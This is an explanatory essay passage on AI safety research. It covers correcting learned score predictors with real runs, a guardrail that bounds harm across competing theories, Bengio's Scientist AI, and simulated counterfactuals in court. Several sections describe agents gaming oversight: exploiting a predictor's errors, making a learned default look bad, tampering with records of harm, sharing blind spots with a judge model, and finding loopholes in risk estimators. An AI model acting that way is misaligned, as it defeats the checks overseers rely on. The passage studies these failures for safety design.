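If some actions can be carried out for real, their results can correct the model's predictions. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train agents to write machine-learning programs for data competitions. The agents were rewarded for each program's score, but running every program is slow and expensive, so a language model predicted the scores.

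The paper divides the model's error into bias, which remains after averaging repeated predictions for the same program, and random noise. Its analysis shows that bias can limit how good the agent becomes, however long it trains. To reduce both kinds of error, the system actually runs the programs in about 10% of the groups of attempts and uses the results in two ways.

One correction translates predicted scores into real ones. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 score 0.5 on average when run, the system replaces 0.8 with 0.5. It updates this translation at every training step because the agent's programs keep changing. The other correction gives more weight to the programs that were actually run. They start with about twice the weight of the others, and this rises to four times if the model's squared error later triples.

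These are the results for the larger of the two agents, as average percentiles on the competitions' leaderboards:

| Source of the rewards | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Every program run | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and some real runs, uncorrected | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Predictions and some real runs, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

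Adding real runs helped only a little until the system also used them to correct the predictions. The corrected version beat full execution with less than a third of the resources, and the smaller agent showed the same pattern. The theory predicts only that the two methods eventually reach the same level, so some of the corrected version's lead may be due to chance.

The translation can lower a group of scores or make them equal, but it can never reverse their order. If the model rates a broken program above a working one, the broken program will still score at least as high after the translation. If the agent started to exploit such a mistake, the real runs would show a growing error, and the system would rely more on those runs.

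The shop could use the same approach for actions it can try on a test server. But it has no real result to check against when it asks what would have happened on the night of the outage, or in a year without the agent.

### Defaults learned from the agent, and judges built from it

When a model learns the default from an agent's own records, the agent's behaviour can change the default it is compared with. Suppose the shop's agent begins restarting every healthy server and leaves only failing ones running. If the loss rate is 10% after restarts and 80% without them, a model with no data on the servers' condition would estimate that a restart lowers the risk of loss by 70 percentage points, even though restarting a healthy server raises it by five.

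The agent doesn't need to plan this. If its reward is the apparent improvement over the default, training will strengthen whatever makes the default look bad. Recording the servers' condition would not be enough either, because the logs would then contain no healthy server that the agent had left running. The shop could avoid the problem by learning the default from records made before the agent arrived, or by barring the agent from intervening on some randomly chosen nights.

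An agent could also interfere with the record of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theory that the data show when harm occurs with the theory that they show when someone records it. Both theories fit equally well as long as the records are accurate, so the data can't show which one a model should use. If the agent tampers with the records, the wrong theory will start to fit the data better.

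Another concern is a judge built from the same model as the agent. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues used the same language model as the starting point for the agent and as the predictor of its scores, to make sure the agent wasn't just learning from a stronger model. But if that model tends to overlook a certain bug, the agent will write programs with the bug and the predictor will give them good scores.

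The case for both problems rests mainly on argument. The arithmetic of the shop's default is sound, but it doesn't show how often trained agents would drift into such behaviour. The household game offers some indirect evidence of shared blind spots, since one model's simulations improved a weaker model's single decisions but not the simulating model's own. Yang and colleagues found that agents trained on predictions alone scored 2.3 to 3.2 points lower than agents trained on real runs, but any inaccurate predictor could cause that gap. A proper test would compare two equally accurate judges, one from the agent's own model family and one from another, and check both against executed results.

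### Acting on the highest plausible risk

A more cautious system would estimate how much harm an action could plausibly do and refuse it if that is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how to do this with many competing theories of the world. Each theory's probability rises or falls with how well it predicts the data, and each theory gives its own estimate of the chance that an action does harm.

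The system ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if

P(theory) ≥ α × (total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it)

and then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it has kept. A small α keeps more theories and makes the system more cautious.

For the shop, suppose three theories reproduce all of its loss rates but disagree about how often a restart causes a loss that would not otherwise have happened:

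| Theory | Probability | Chance that a restart does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 4% |
| B | 25% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 12% |

The average estimate is 5.4%. With α = 0.1, the system keeps A and B but drops C, whose 5% is less than a tenth of the total. The bound is then 8%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and the bound is 12%. If the shop's limit is 10%, the agent may restart servers in the first case but not in the second. More data of the same kind can't separate the three theories. The bound correctly reflects this, but the shop may have to give up restarts permanently even if theory A is true.

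The guarantee depends on the probability the system initially assigned to the true theory. If α is less than δ times that probability, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true risk never exceeds the bound. This covers every action at every time, so the agent can search through any number of actions without weakening the guarantee, a protection that an average estimate doesn't provide.

The assumptions are demanding: the true theory must be on the list with a probability above zero, the system must calculate the probabilities correctly, and someone must define harm in terms the theories can predict. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and a searching agent could again exploit its errors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

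They tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. The system considered 1,024 equally likely theories of how the arms pay, so 95% confidence would require α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the system blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It blocked very little when α was close to one, and the machine often exploded. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates.

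Even a system using the true risks did badly when it allowed too much risk per action. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

Some refusals of harmless text may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for certain policies on what a language model may write, no program can decide in every case whether a text breaks the policy. Under such a policy, blocking every forbidden text also means blocking infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not establish how often this would happen in ordinary use.

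### The Scientist AI

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing this line of work under the name Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

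Training also never rewards the model for what happens after it answers. The model learns from a fixed dataset, so influencing what people record later brings no reward in that round of training. The designers require it to treat its own published predictions as interventions, which is meant to prevent the self-delusion seen in the game with the prize and the frog.

As a guardrail, the model estimates the odds of harm if the system releases an answer and if it takes the default action of withholding it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds by more than a set factor. The guardrail uses the model's own probability with a safety margin, not the highest estimate among plausible theories. In the shop example, that probability would be the 5.4% average, which depends on how plausible the three theories seemed at the start.

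The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would let serious harm past the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards such coordination. They have not measured either number for a real system.

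The argument concerns a predictor that develops goals. It does not cover unintentional errors, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries or the safety of agents that use the predictor. This gap is serious for an agent choosing among thousands of actions, because its search could repeatedly pick out the predictor's unintentional errors. The selected errors would then all be in the same direction, even though the predictor never coordinated them.

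LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, but its Scientist AI is still in development.

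### Simulated alternatives in court

The same predictions could help people decide who was responsible after something has gone wrong. In *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues consider a future system that reconstructs a road accident in 3D from video, sound and witness statements. A lawyer could then change the driver's speed from 40 to 25 miles per hour and see whether the car still hits the pedestrian. No single system could do all of this when they first wrote the paper in 2023.

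They expect such simulations to make legal arguments more precise. Courts often compare what someone did with what a "reasonable person" would have done, usually without spelling out what that would be. A simulation would have to specify how fast a reasonable pedestrian walks and where she looks. Running many versions could show a range of reasonable behaviour and where the actual behaviour falls within it. Simulations could also help judges and jurors follow a complicated sequence of events.

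Kirfel and colleagues suggest testing the system's accuracy by withholding one camera's footage and checking whether the reconstruction predicts it. Skid marks and debris could provide further checks. But these checks only test the account of what happened, so a reconstruction could match the footage from every camera and still be wrong about whether the pedestrian would have stepped back if the car had been slower.

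Kirfel and colleagues worry mainly about how convincing the animations would be. Jurors may believe a realistic animation simply because they have seen it, and may not realise how uncertain it is. Repeated scenes of injury could also make them less sensitive to the harm. And because the model has to invent details, it could rely on stereotypes. For example, a model that reconstructs a teenager looking at a phone might make her careless in every alternative version too. Kirfel and colleagues base these warnings on earlier research into animations and image generators, and did not test them on jurors.

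They propose several safeguards:

- Simulations should be physically accurate but show people as plain figures, without features that suggest age, sex or race.
- Alternative behaviour should be within the person's abilities and normal for the place.
- Courts should see several different simulations, each labelled with its uncertainty.
- Both sides should have equal access to the model, and each should be able to rerun the other's simulation with different assumptions.

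Equal access matters because of the selection effect. Suppose the pedestrian escapes injury in only 10% of the simulations in which she behaves slightly differently. A lawyer who runs 20 such simulations has an 88% chance of getting at least one in which the pedestrian escapes, and could show the jury only that one. A court could require each side to state its question before running the model and to disclose every run.

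Rerunning the other side's simulation would also show how much its result depends on assumptions that no evidence can check. In a lawsuit over the database restart, the customer's expert could present a model that gives a 75% probability of necessity, and the shop's expert one that gives 25%. The court would learn more from both models than from either alone, but it would still have to decide who bears the burden of the uncertainty.
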